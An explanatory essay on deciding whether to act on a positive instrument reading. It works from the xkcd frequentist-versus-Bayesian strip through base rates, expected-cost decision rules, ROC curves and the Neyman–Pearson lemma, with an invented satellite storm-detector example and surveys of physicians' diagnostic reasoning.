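# Deciding Whether to Act on a Positive Instrument Reading

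## What does a positive reading tell you, and what does it leave out?

Many decisions depend on an instrument that gives a yes-or-no reading. When a smoke alarm sounds, a blood test comes back positive, or a monitor indicates a solar storm, somebody has to decide whether to act on it. Statistics and decision theory both study this choice. The right choice depends on how often the event happens, how often the instrument gives false positives and false negatives, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Considering only the instrument's error rate can lead to the wrong choice, as a well-known cartoon shows.

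In November 2012, Randall Munroe's webcomic xkcd ran a strip about two statisticians, labeled a frequentist and a Bayesian, with a neutrino detector. It is night, so they can't see the sun. The detector registers whether the sun has exploded, then rolls two dice. It gives a false answer if both show six and the true answer otherwise. The detector answers yes. The frequentist calculates that the chance of two sixes is 1 in 36, which is below 0.05, and concludes that the sun has exploded. The Bayesian offers to bet $50 that it hasn't.

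The bet is obviously the better judgement. Explaining why requires a few terms. The *event* is what the instrument is meant to detect, here an exploding sun. The *base rate* (r) is the probability of the event before anyone looks at the reading. The *hit rate* (h), which medical writers call sensitivity, is the probability of a positive reading when the event has happened. The *false negative rate* (m) is 1 − h. The *false positive rate* (f) is the probability of a positive reading when the event has not happened; medical writers usually report specificity, 1 − f, instead. For the detector in the strip, h is 35/36, and m and f are both 1/36. These three figures don't depend on how often suns explode, which is the base rate that the first statistician never used.

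### Counting the cases

Suppose the sun has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding on any given night, a figure invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose also that the detector runs on each of 36 million such nights.

| | Sun has exploded | Sun has not exploded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector answers yes | 35 | 999,999 | 1,000,034 |
| Detector answers no | 1 | 34,999,965 | 34,999,966 |
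| Total | 36 | 35,999,964 | 36,000,000 |

The detector reads yes, so the two statisticians' night is one of the 1,000,034 in the top row. The sun has exploded on 35 of those nights, so the *posterior probability*, meaning the probability of the event given the reading, is about 1 in 28,600. Almost every yes is false, even though the detector is right on 35 nights out of 36, because the false alarms come from nearly 36 million quiet nights and the true ones come from only 36 nights when the sun exploded.

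The same calculation is quicker in odds (the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it isn't):

posterior odds = r/(1 − r) × h/f

The last factor, h/f, is the *likelihood ratio* of a positive reading, meaning how many times more probable the reading is if the event has happened than if it has not. Here it is (35/36) ÷ (1/36) = 35. It would be 36 only if the detector never missed an explosion, but the dice can reverse a true yes as well as a true no, so it misses one in 36. People often say 36, and a commenter in *XKCD—Frequentist vs. Bayesians*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, wrote 36 before changing it. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by 35 gives about 1 to 28,571, which agrees with the table.

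The exact value of the invented base rate hardly matters for the bet. At even money, betting against the explosion is the better side whenever the base rate is below 1 in 36, so one in a million could be too low by a factor of 27,000 and the bet would still be a good one. A fan wiki's page on the strip, explain xkcd's *Frequentists vs. Bayesians*, gives a much lower base rate. It takes the sun's lifespan as ten billion years, supposes that someone consults the detector hourly through every night, and calculates a base rate of 1 in 4.38 × 10¹³ and a posterior probability of roughly 1 in 1.25 trillion.

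A yes from the detector is still strong evidence. It multiplies the odds by 35, which would be enough if the event were more common. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health institute. A rapid Covid test has a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%, so its likelihood ratio is 40, close to that of the cartoon's detector. A positive result is right 2% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 have the infection, and 81.6% of the time when 1,000 in 10,000 have it.

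Even a very accurate instrument can give mostly false positives when the condition it detects is rare. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* gives the example of a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity for a disease that one person in a thousand has. If 100,000 people take it, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 999 of the 99,900 who are well, which means fewer than one in ten positive results are correct.

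### What the two statisticians disagree about

The 1/36 in the strip is a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that nothing is going on (the *null hypothesis*, which here is that the sun is still there). By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The strip gives the value as 0.027, though 0.028 is closer. The first statistician calculated the p-value correctly apart from this rounding, but treated it as the probability that the yes was false. In the table, the p-value is the 999,999 false alarms divided by all 35,999,964 nights without an explosion, or 2.8%. To get the probability that this yes is false, we divide the same false alarms by the 1,000,034 nights with a yes, which gives 99.997%.

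The mistake so far is about fractions, but the labels "frequentist" and "Bayesian" refer to an older disagreement about what a probability is. To a *frequentist*, a probability is a long-run frequency, or how often something would happen over many repetitions. Whether the sun has exploded tonight is a fact about a single night that nobody can repeat, so frequentists assign probabilities to procedures instead, and judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong with repeated use. To a *Bayesian*, a probability is a degree of belief, which one can have about anything one is unsure of, including whether the sun has exploded tonight. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability and updates it on the data with the multiplication above, which is a form of Bayes' theorem.

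Frequentists and Bayesians both accept Bayes' theorem, but they disagree about what can serve as a base rate. If a registry shows that one person in a thousand has a disease, both will use that recorded frequency. If the base rate is only somebody's degree of belief, only a Bayesian will use it. One contributor to *XKCD—Frequentist vs. Bayesians* remarked that strict frequentists would therefore deny that an exploding sun has a probability at all, though this doesn't commit them to believing the detector. Another contributor, summarising the philosopher Deborah Mayo, pointed out that frequentists also use background knowledge, but don't express it as a number for how strongly they believed the hypothesis beforehand.

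Andrew Gelman, a statistician well known for Bayesian work, thought the strip unfair for much the same reason. *Andrew Gelman on whether this strip is fair to frequentists*, a comment in the same thread, quotes his objection. Gelman wrote that frequentists have many principles and know that no single one fits every setting, and that a test with a 1/36 chance of error is plainly the wrong tool when true positives are extremely rare. He therefore thought the strip compared a sensible Bayesian with a frequentist who "blindly follows the advice of shallow textbooks". He put some of the blame on the textbooks, which explain in their probability chapters that an accurate test for a rare condition produces mostly false positives, but don't mention this when they cover hypothesis testing. Thomas Lumley (2012), in *XKCD misfire*, said more bluntly that people who learnt frequentist statistics from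 bad textbooks and Bayesian statistics from good statisticians blame frequentist philosophy for the textbooks' faults.

Munroe replied on Gelman's blog and accepted the criticism of the labels. According to the passages that explain xkcd reproduces, they were an afterthought, and Munroe "genuinely didn't realize Frequentists and Bayesians were actual camps of people". *Randall Munroe Responds to Gelman's Criticism of XKCD*, a Hacker News thread started by aaronjg (2012), preserves the sign-off, in which Munroe was "95.45% confident" of avoiding such mischaracterisations in future. That figure is the share of a normal distribution within two standard deviations of its mean. Munroe stood by the point about significance tests. Munroe had noticed that the correct answer comes as a surprise in the usual teaching examples, such as cancer screening, and had wanted a case in which the naive answer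 was obvious nonsense.

I think Gelman is right to criticize Munroe's strip, because no school of statistics teaches that a p-value is the probability that a finding is false. But I think Munroe is right that people make this mistake, and many do when the event is less absurd than an exploding sun.

### What doctors answer

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students, residents and attending physicians at Harvard about a disease that one person in a thousand has and a test with a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, if nothing else is known about that person. NEJM CardioExchange's *"Numbers Traps" in Clinical Practice* (2011) reports that 11 of the 60 (18%) answered correctly and 27 answered 95%. The correct answer is about 2%. In a group of 1,000 people, one is ill and about 50 of the others test positive, so at most one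 in about 51 people who test positive has the disease. The question doesn't state how often the test detects the disease when it is present, but a test that missed some of the sick would only make the answer lower.

In 2014, Manrai and colleagues asked a group of 61 physicians, other hospital staff and students the same question. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that 14 (23%) answered correctly, including 6 of the 25 attending physicians and 2 of the 10 medical students. The most common answer was again 95%.

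The missing hit rate doesn't seem to explain people's answers, because the median was still 95% when the question gave a hit rate of 100%. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) put that version to 553 American primary-care practitioners in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) got the same median from 414 family physicians in Istanbul in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*.

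The share of people who answer correctly varies with the question, but none of the results is reassuring. Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, gave 681 French-speaking clinicians and students a problem about a Covid test, and 15% came within five percentage points of the correct answer, 26%. More than a third answered within a point of 90%, the test's hit rate. The best result comes from Seoul, where Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Assessing statistical literacy in medical students and doctors*, found that 49.3% of 594 students and doctors answered a mammogram question correctly. But the question had four options, so guessing alone would have produced about 25% correct answers. In the newest study, from November 2026, Hefter and colleagues gave eight problems to 30 physicians and 56 students. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93%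 of answers were wrong, and respondents were often confident in their wrong answers. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, although specialists and senior physicians did better than residents.

Psychologists call it *base-rate neglect* when people give the base rate too little weight or none, and the *inverse fallacy* when people mistake the hit rate for the posterior probability. The people who answered 90% in the French survey presumably committed the inverse fallacy.

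In general, people probably underuse base rates rather than ignore them completely. The classic evidence for complete neglect is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) recounts. Their subjects read short personality sketches of people from a group of 100 professionals and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some subjects learnt that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse. The odds on "engineer" should have differed between the conditions by a factor of (70/30)², or 5.44, but the answers were essentially the same. When *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeated one of these problems with over 2,000 people, the average answer was 52% with 30 engineers and 68% with 70. In odds, those averages differ by a factor of a little under 2, so people did use the base rate, but not nearly enough.

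Stating the problem in counts of people seems to help people answer correctly. According to NEJM CardioExchange, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gave the Harvard question to Stanford undergraduates, and 3 in 25 got it right. When they reworded it in numbers of people ("out of every 1000 people who are perfectly healthy, 50"), 19 in 25 did. The reworded version also told them that every sick person tests positive, so it changed more than the format. Lakhlifi and colleagues gave equivalent information in both versions and assigned participants at random. Counts raised the share correct from 9% to 21%. Most participants still got it wrong, which fits a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, cited in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, in which 76% of participants still failed.

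Even a correct probability doesn't settle what a doctor should do. Morgan and colleagues also asked about treatment, in the case of a woman with a fever, a cough and suspected pneumonia. Of the 553 practitioners, 551 would have given antibiotics after a chest X-ray that showed pneumonia, and 401 would still have given them after one that did not. Their median estimate of the chance of pneumonia in that second case was 50%, against 10–19% on the published evidence, so many of them had the probability wrong. Whether they were also wrong to treat depends on how much harm a needless course of antibiotics does and how much harm untreated pneumonia does.

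Gelman had a similar complaint about the cartoon's last panel. If the sun has exploded, money is worthless, so anyone of either school should be willing to bet $50 that it hasn't, and the offer reveals very little about what the person believes. In medicine the stakes are usually less lopsided, but the decision should still account for the harm of each possible mistake, weighted by its probability. A 2% chance of disease may justify a second blood test but not surgery. The table of counts is the same in both cases, and it doesn't include the harm from a needless operation or a missed illness.

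## When does acting on a positive reading cost less than ignoring it?

After a positive reading, there are two possible mistakes: acting when there is no event, and not acting when there is one. The *cost of a false positive* (C_FP) is how much more acting costs than not acting when there is no event. The *cost of a false negative* (C_FN) is how much more not acting costs than acting when there is an event. Since nobody knows at the time whether there is an event, it makes sense to compare the *expected costs* of acting and not acting, which are averages weighted by the probability of each outcome.

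Suppose a satellite operator reads a solar storm detector once a day and decides whether to switch the satellite off until the next day. All the figures here are invented. Storms come on one day in a thousand (r = 0.001). The detector sounds an alarm on 95% of storm days (h = 0.95) and on 2% of quiet days (f = 0.02). Switching off on a quiet day wastes $100,000 of service (C_FP). Leaving the satellite on through a storm costs $10 million more than switching it off (C_FN). Over 100,000 days, the averages are as follows.

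| | Storm | No storm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No alarm | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Acting on every alarm costs about $750 million less than ignoring them all, even though only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (4.5%) are correct. If the operator ignores every alarm, the 95 storms cost $950 million. If the operator switches off every time, the 1,998 false alarms cost $199.8 million.

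### Deriving the rule

A positive reading can come about in two ways. Either the event has happened and the instrument has detected it, which has probability r·h, or nothing has happened and the instrument has given a false alarm, which has probability (1 − r)·f. The posterior probability of the event, p, is the share of positive readings that are true:

p = r·h / [r·h + (1 − r)·f]

Ignoring the reading costs C_FN if the event has happened and nothing extra if it hasn't, so the expected cost of ignoring it is p·C_FN. Acting costs C_FP if the event hasn't happened, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p)·C_FP. For a single storm alarm, these come to about $454,000 for ignoring it and $95,000 for switching off. Substituting the formula for p gives:

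expected cost of ignoring = r·h·C_FN / [r·h + (1 − r)·f]

expected cost of acting = (1 − r)·f·C_FP / [r·h + (1 − r)·f]

The denominators are the same. Each is the overall probability of a positive reading, which has no effect on which cost is larger, so it cancels. After a positive reading, then, acting is cheaper if

**r·h·C_FN > (1 − r)·f·C_FP**

For the operator, the left side is 0.001 × 0.95 × $10 million = $9,500 a day and the right side is 0.999 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $1,998 a day. If the two sides were equal, acting on the reading and ignoring it would cost the same.

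This is a standard result. MIT's course notes *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) derive it in the same way, by writing down the two expected costs after the observation and cancelling the shared denominator. Nowak (2011), in *Introduction to Detection Theory*, derives the result without calculating a posterior probability. Nowak adds up the expected cost of a whole decision procedure over its four possible outcomes (two decisions, each of which can be right or wrong). Each possible observation contributes separately to that total, so the procedure with the lowest expected cost picks the lower-cost action for each observation. Nowak also lets correct decisions have a cost. Only the differences between costs remain in the final formula, which is why C_FP and C_FN are defined above as differences.

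### The same rule in other forms

Rearranging the inequality gives four other versions equivalent to it. They require different information, so one is often easier to use than the rest.

| Act on a positive reading if | For the operator |
| --- | --- |
| posterior probability > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) | 4.5% > 0.99% |
| likelihood ratio h/f > K, where K = (1 − r)·C_FP / (r·C_FN) | 47.5 > 9.99 |
| share of positive readings that are false < C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN) | 95.5% < 99.0% |
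| false positive rate f < h · [r/(1 − r)] · [C_FN/C_FP] | 2% < 9.5% |

**Posterior probability.** Acting has the lower expected cost when p·C_FN > (1 − p)·C_FP, which rearranges to p > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). The limit on the right, also given in the table, is the *break-even probability*, at which acting and not acting have the same expected cost. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a paper on fairness in automated classification, gives an example in which a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 3, so the break-even probability is 1/4.

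The break-even probability is one half only when the two mistakes are equally bad. Otherwise it can be right to act on something that is probably false. Elkan (2001) calls this the essence of the subject in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. His example is a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. The storm alarm is a more extreme case, since the operator should switch off whenever the chance of a storm is above about 1%.

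The calculation also works backwards, from the probability at which someone would act to how bad they consider a missed case relative to an unnecessary action. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20%, the odds are 1 to 4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* makes the same conversion for referring a cell sample to an expert. Referring it at a 5% risk of cancer implies that a missed cancer is about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while waiting for a 30% risk implies that it is about 2.3 times as bad.

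Dividing both sides of the rule by r·f·C_FN leaves the *likelihood ratio*, h/f, on the left and the *critical ratio*, K, on the right. The likelihood ratio depends only on the detector and is the same for any owner, while K depends on how often storms come and what mistakes cost the particular operator. Two operators with identical detectors can therefore be right to respond differently to the same alarm.

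K is also the strength of evidence needed to change a decision. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) shows that someone who would choose not to act given only the prior odds should change that choice only if the likelihood ratio of the new evidence is at least K, the cost ratio divided by those odds. Without a detector, the operator would leave the satellite on. To justify switching it off, a reading has to be at least about ten times more probable in a storm than on a quiet day. The alarm meets this threshold because it is 47.5 times more probable in a storm.

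**Share of positives that are false.** This is 1 minus the posterior form, but it's perhaps the most practical, because the operator can check it against a logbook without knowing r, h or f. A missed storm costs 100 times as much as a wasted day, so acting on alarms costs less than ignoring them as long as there are fewer than 100 false alarms for each true one. In the example there are about 21.

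Solving the rule for f gives the highest false positive rate at which an alarm with a given hit rate is still worth acting on, which here is 9.5%. This limit depends heavily on the base rate. If storms came on only one day in 10,000, the limit would be about 0.95%, and the operator should ignore the same detector's alarms.

### Is the instrument worth consulting at all?

So far we have compared acting with not acting after the alarm sounds. The operator could also do without the detector and make the same choice every day. A *policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, for what to do at each possible reading, and three policies are worth comparing.

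| Policy | Storm days left on | Quiet days switched off | Cost over 100,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | $1,000 million |
| Always act | 0 | 99,900 | $9,990 million |
| Follow the detector | 5 | 1,998 | $249.8 million |

(The only other policy is to switch off on the days without an alarm and stay on when it sounds. It costs about $10,740 million, which is worse than everything in the table.)

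All these totals leave out costs that even an operator with perfect foresight would bear, such as the service lost by switching off on days when a storm comes. Following the detector costs $249.8 million, of which $50 million comes from five missed storms and the rest from false alarms. Although the detector is far from perfect, following it saves three-quarters of what storms would cost an operator who never switched off.

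To see when an instrument is worth following in general, we need the expected cost of each policy for a single reading. Never acting costs r·C_FN, and always acting costs (1 − r)·C_FP. Following the instrument costs

r·m·C_FN + (1 − r)·f·C_FP

where m is the false negative rate, 1 − h. The two terms are the expected cost of missed events and the expected cost of false alarms.

Following the instrument is cheaper than never acting if r·m·C_FN + (1 − r)·f·C_FP < r·C_FN. Moving the missed events to the right leaves r·(1 − m)·C_FN there, and 1 − m is h, so this is the original rule again, K < h/f. Following is cheaper than always acting if r·m·C_FN < (1 − r)·(1 − f)·C_FP, which rearranges to K > m/(1 − f). An instrument is therefore worth consulting if

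**m/(1 − f) < K < h/f**

The figure on the left, m/(1 − f), is the likelihood ratio of a negative reading. If K is below it, a negative reading isn't reassuring enough to justify doing nothing, so the operator should act whatever the detector shows. If K is above h/f, even a positive reading is too weak to justify acting. In the example, the condition is 0.051 < 9.99 < 47.5. K is well within both limits, so the operator should act only on a positive reading.

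If the instrument is more likely to give a positive reading when the event has happened than when it hasn't (h > f), it can fail only one of the two limits at a time. K equals the cost of always acting divided by the cost of never acting (in the table, $9,990 million ÷ $1,000 million = 9.99). When K is above 1, never acting is the cheaper of the two fixed policies, so the instrument has to beat that. When K is below 1, it has to beat always acting.

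The storm detector is useful over a fairly wide range of conditions. If the other figures stay the same, the operator should follow it as long as storms come more often than one day in 4,751 and less often than about one day in six. If storms stay at one day in a thousand, the operator should follow it as long as a day's lost service costs between about $511 and about $475,000. Outside these ranges the detector may be just as accurate, but its readings shouldn't change what the operator does.

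The American practitioners whom Morgan and colleagues surveyed about pneumonia may have been in that position. Most would have given antibiotics even after a clear chest X-ray, when the chance of pneumonia is only 10–19%. Treating at 10% makes sense if untreated pneumonia is more than nine times as harmful as a needless course of antibiotics, and at 19% if it is a little over four times as harmful. Doctors who believe that could reasonably give antibiotics to everyone like this patient. They wouldn't need the X-ray to make that decision, though they might still want it for other reasons.

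Medical researchers make the same comparison under the name *decision curve analysis*. They calculate a test's *net benefit*, which *Intercontinental validation of a clinical prediction model*, a study of deaths after hip fractures, gives as

net benefit = h·r − f·(1 − r) × (odds at the threshold probability)

The threshold probability is the break-even probability, and the odds at that probability are C_FP/C_FN. So net benefit is the left side of the rule minus the right side, all divided by C_FN. For the storm detector, it is about 0.00075 per day. Multiplying the unrounded value by $10 million and by 100,000 days gives $750.2 million, exactly what following the detector saves compared with never acting. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the basic idea, which is older than the name, to a formula by Peirce. He took the number of true positives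 times the profit from each, subtracted the number of false positives times the loss from each, and divided the result by the number of cases.

Researchers usually can't assume that all patients weigh the two harms the same way, so they plot net benefit over a range of thresholds and compare it with treating everyone and treating no one. In *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, the reasonable thresholds for a model are those between the points where its curve crosses the lines for these two default policies. For the storm detector, the same method gives a range from 0.0051%, the chance of a storm on a day without an alarm, to 4.5%, the chance on a day with one. The operator's break-even probability of 0.99% is within this range. Requiring it to be there is the same as the condition on K, stated in terms of posterior probabilities.

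Engineers can also hold the costs and base rate fixed and vary the instrument. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), a paper on non-destructive inspection of structures, maps expected cost and the best action against the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. On such a map, with h on the vertical axis and f on the horizontal, the two limits given earlier are lines with slope K. One passes through the point where both rates are 0, and the other through the point where both are 1. An instrument is worth following if it lies above both lines.

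Acting on every reading from a poor instrument can cost more than having no instrument, because some of those readings should have been ignored. If the owner knows the error rates and is willing to disregard the result, consulting the instrument can't raise the expected cost, apart from the price of the reading. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* proves a version of this second claim, in which someone who changes course only when the likelihood ratio reaches K has an expected cost no higher than before the evidence arrived.

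### A popular version of the rule with the wrong error rate

In November 2012, Gelman's objections to the cartoon reached Hacker News in pav3l's thread *I don't like this cartoon* (2012). One long comment there argued that the cartoon isn't really about frequentists and Bayesians, because "everybody will agree" on how to decide whether to shut down a satellite after an instrument gives a yes. According to the comment, one should calculate

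r·m·C_FN

and compare it with (1 − r)·f·C_FP. This has the false negative rate, m, where the hit rate, h, should be.

The commenter was almost certainly Keith Winstein. The comment links to "my writeup" of an example about drawing cookies from jars, and the same example appears in *Bayesianness and Frequentism* (Winstein, 2009), the slides for a talk at MIT. The talk's announcement, *Statistics and the Non-Conflict between Bayesians and Frequentists* (2009), describes him as a Wall Street Journal science and medicine reporter on leave from a doctorate at MIT.

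The comment's formula should compare the cost of ignoring positive readings with the cost of acting on them. Instead, it compares the two parts of the cost of following the instrument with each other. This is an easy slip to make because "false negative rate" and "cost of false negative" seem to belong together. They do in the cost of following the instrument, where r·m·C_FN is the expected cost of the events it misses, and the MIT notes include the same product in their formula for the overall risk of a test. But those misses happen only when the instrument gives a negative reading. After a positive reading, the only way to miss an event is to ignore a true alarm, and true alarms have probability r·h.

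For the storm detector, the comment's formula gives the wrong answer. Over 100,000 days, it compares $50 million for missed storms with $199.8 million for false alarms, so the operator would ignore the alarm. The correct comparison is $950 million with $199.8 million, which favors acting on the alarm. With these costs and error rates, the formula is wrong whenever storms come less often than one day in 251 but more often than one day in 4,751.

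A more sensitive detector makes the problem worse. Suppose an upgrade cuts the false negative rate from 5% to 1% and leaves the false positive rate unchanged. An alarm is now slightly better evidence of a storm, and the cost of ignoring the alarms rises from $950 million to $990 million. But the corresponding figure in the comment's formula falls from $50 million to $10 million, which makes the case for acting seem weaker.

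If an instrument has no false negatives, m is zero and the formula in the comment never favors acting, however common or disastrous the event. Winstein's slides give an example in which somebody has poisoned a king, and the governors of two islands have a blood test for contact with the poison. The test has no false negatives and a 1% false positive rate. The law requires 95% certainty of guilt to jail anyone. If we treat 95% as the break-even probability, jailing an innocent person is 19 times as bad as releasing a guilty one. Suppose half the islanders took part in the plot, rather than the 10% that one governor in the slides assumes. Someone who tests positive then has a 99% chance of being guilty, so the correct rule is to jail them, even though the formula would rule out jailing anyone.

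With the cartoon's detector, this version of the comparison has a different fault, which is that the reading has no effect on it. The detector's two error rates are equal, so m and f cancel and the comparison becomes r·C_FN against (1 − r)·C_FP, the same as it would be without a detector. The reading should multiply the left side by 35 relative to the right.

None of the replies in the thread pointed out the mistake, and the commenter later cited the formula as a worked-out example. But a few lines after the formula, the same comment describes the correct method, in which a Bayesian multiplies the posterior probability by the cost of a false negative, multiplies the complement by the cost of a false positive, and picks the action with the lower expected cost. That procedure gives r·h·C_FN on the left, which contradicts the formula it was supposed to match. Replacing "false negative rate"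 with "hit rate" fixes the formula and preserves the comment's main claim, that a frequentist and a Bayesian would make the same decision.

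## At what level should the instrument raise the alarm?

So far the storm detector has either sounded an alarm or stayed silent. Most instruments produce a number, such as the concentration of an antibody in a blood sample, and somebody has chosen the level above which that number counts as positive. A different level would give different error rates, so an operator who can adjust it has more options than following or ignoring alarms at the manufacturer's setting.

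Suppose the operator has a cheaper detector that gives a daily reading. On quiet days the readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On storm days the standard deviation is the same but the mean is 3. The two curves overlap, so the detector will miss some storms and raise some false alarms wherever the alarm level is set. With the same base rate and costs as before, the average results over 100,000 days would be as follows.

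| Alarm above | Hit rate | False positive rate | Storms missed | False alarms | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 2.3 | 15,850 | $1,608 million |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 6.7 | 6,674 | $734 million |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 15.9 | 2,273 | $386 million |
| 2.27 | 76.7% | 1.2% | 23.3 | 1,159 | $349 million |
| 2.5 | 69.1% | 0.6% | 30.9 | 620 | $371 million |
| 3.0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 50.0 | 135 | $513 million |

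The cheapest alarm level is about 2.27, but it misses almost a quarter of the storms. A level of 1.0 catches nearly all of them, but costs more than the $1,000 million cost of never switching the satellite off.

### The ROC curve

An *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve* is a graph of the hit rate against the false positive rate, with one point for each possible level. At a very high level the alarm never sounds, so both rates are 0 and the point is in the bottom left corner. As the level comes down, the point moves up and to the right, until the alarm sounds every day and both rates are 100%. If the readings had nothing to do with storms, the two rates would be equal at every level and the curve would be a straight diagonal. The better the instrument, the further its curve rises above that diagonal.

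Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen storm-day reading is higher than a randomly chosen quiet-day reading. The area is 50% for a useless instrument and about 98% for this detector. It covers every alarm level, including ones nobody would choose, so the operator can't use it to decide where to set the alarm.

Whoever sets the alarm level chooses a point on the curve, which is itself a property of the instrument. With the alarm at 1.5, the detector catches 93% of storms, and at 2.5 it catches 69%. Someone who saw only those two hit rates might think they came from different detectors. Metz argues for the curve on these grounds in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, starting from the limitations of describing a medical test by a single sensitivity and specificity.

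### Which readings should count as positive?

With this detector, high readings are obviously the suspicious ones. It's less obvious which readings should raise the alarm when an instrument produces several numbers at once, or when its readings become more erratic in a storm. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) solved the general problem of finding the set of readings that gives the highest hit rate for a given false positive rate.

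For a fixed limit on the false-alarm rate, the instrument catches the most storms if a reading counts as positive only when its individual likelihood ratio is above some cut-off. Statisticians call this result the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*. On a continuous scale, the ratio is the height of the storm curve at that reading divided by the height of the quiet curve. Each reading added to the positive set catches some storms and causes some false alarms, and the ratio compares the share of storms caught with the share of quiet periods that trigger an alarm. The best plan is to add the readings with the highest ratios first and work down until the false-alarm limit is reached.

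To prove this, let A be the set of all readings with a likelihood ratio of at least c, and let B be any other set with the same false positive rate.

1. Leave out the readings that are in both sets. Since A and B have the same false positive rate, what remains of A is exactly as probable on a quiet day as what remains of B. Call that probability q.
2. Every reading that remains in A is at least c times as probable in a storm as on a quiet day. Together, these readings have a probability of at least c × q in a storm.
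3. Every reading that remains in B is outside A, so its likelihood ratio is below c. Together, these readings have a probability of at most c × q in a storm.
4. What remains of A therefore contributes at least as much to the hit rate as what remains of B. The shared readings contribute equally to both, so A's hit rate is at least as high as B's.

A set with a lower false positive rate than A can't beat A either, because the limit in step 3 would be even lower.

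For the operator's detector, the likelihood ratio of a reading x is e^(3x − 4.5), which is 1 at a reading of 1.5, about 4.5 at 2.0 and about 20 at 2.5. Because the ratio always rises with x, the lemma implies that the alarm should sound above some level, as one would expect. Neyman and Pearson show that, in the normal case, this holds for any alternative with a higher mean. The operator can therefore know that high readings are evidence of a storm without knowing how strong storms are, but needs to know their strength to find the level that minimizes expected loss.

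The lemma also helps decide what to calculate from raw data. In another example, Neyman and Pearson take five measurements with a known mean and test whether the standard deviation is larger than it should be. The best statistic is the average squared distance from the known mean. At a false positive rate of 1%, this statistic misses a doubled standard deviation 42% of the time, while the ordinary sample variance, which uses distances from the sample's own mean, misses it 49% of the time.

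The lemma gives the highest possible ROC curve for the data. Each point on that curve has the highest true positive rate available at its false positive rate, but the lemma doesn't determine which false positive rate to use. Neyman and Pearson compared that choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views, and they wrote that striking the balance between false positives and misses "must be left to the investigator".

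### The cheapest level

If the base rate and the costs are known, they determine the balance. Suppose the alarm level is at x and the operator considers lowering it very slightly. The readings just below x would then set off the alarm too. On storm days each of these new alarms saves C_FN, and on quiet days each one wastes C_FP. Writing p₁(x) for the height of the storm curve and p₀(x) for the height of the quiet curve, lowering the level reduces the expected cost if

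r·p₁(x)·C_FN > (1 − r)·p₀(x)·C_FP

which rearranges to

**p₁(x)/p₀(x) > (1 − r)·C_FP / (r·C_FN) = K**

The operator should therefore lower the alarm level until the likelihood ratio at that level falls to K. Dudley (2003), in *Decision Theory and Testing Simple Hypotheses*, proves that for readings of any kind, the test with the lowest expected cost has the form given by the lemma, with a cut-off of K.

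K is also the slope of the ROC curve at the point with the lowest expected loss. Lowering the level slightly raises the hit rate in proportion to p₁(x) and the false positive rate in proportion to p₀(x), so the slope at any point is the likelihood ratio at that level. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) shows that only one point has slope K if the likelihood ratio always rises with the reading and goes from below K to above it.

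For the satellite, K is 9.99. Setting e^(3x − 4.5) equal to 9.99 and solving gives

x = 1.5 + ln(9.99)/3 = 2.27

A reading of exactly 2.27 implies a 0.99% chance of a storm, which is the break-even probability from before. An operator who saw the reading each day could make the same decisions without an alarm by calculating the probability of a storm and comparing it with 0.99%.

The alarm level starts at 1.5, halfway between the two means. There are 999 quiet days for each storm, which raises the level by 2.30. Missing a storm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers it by 1.54. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* shows that these two effects add together for two normal curves like these.

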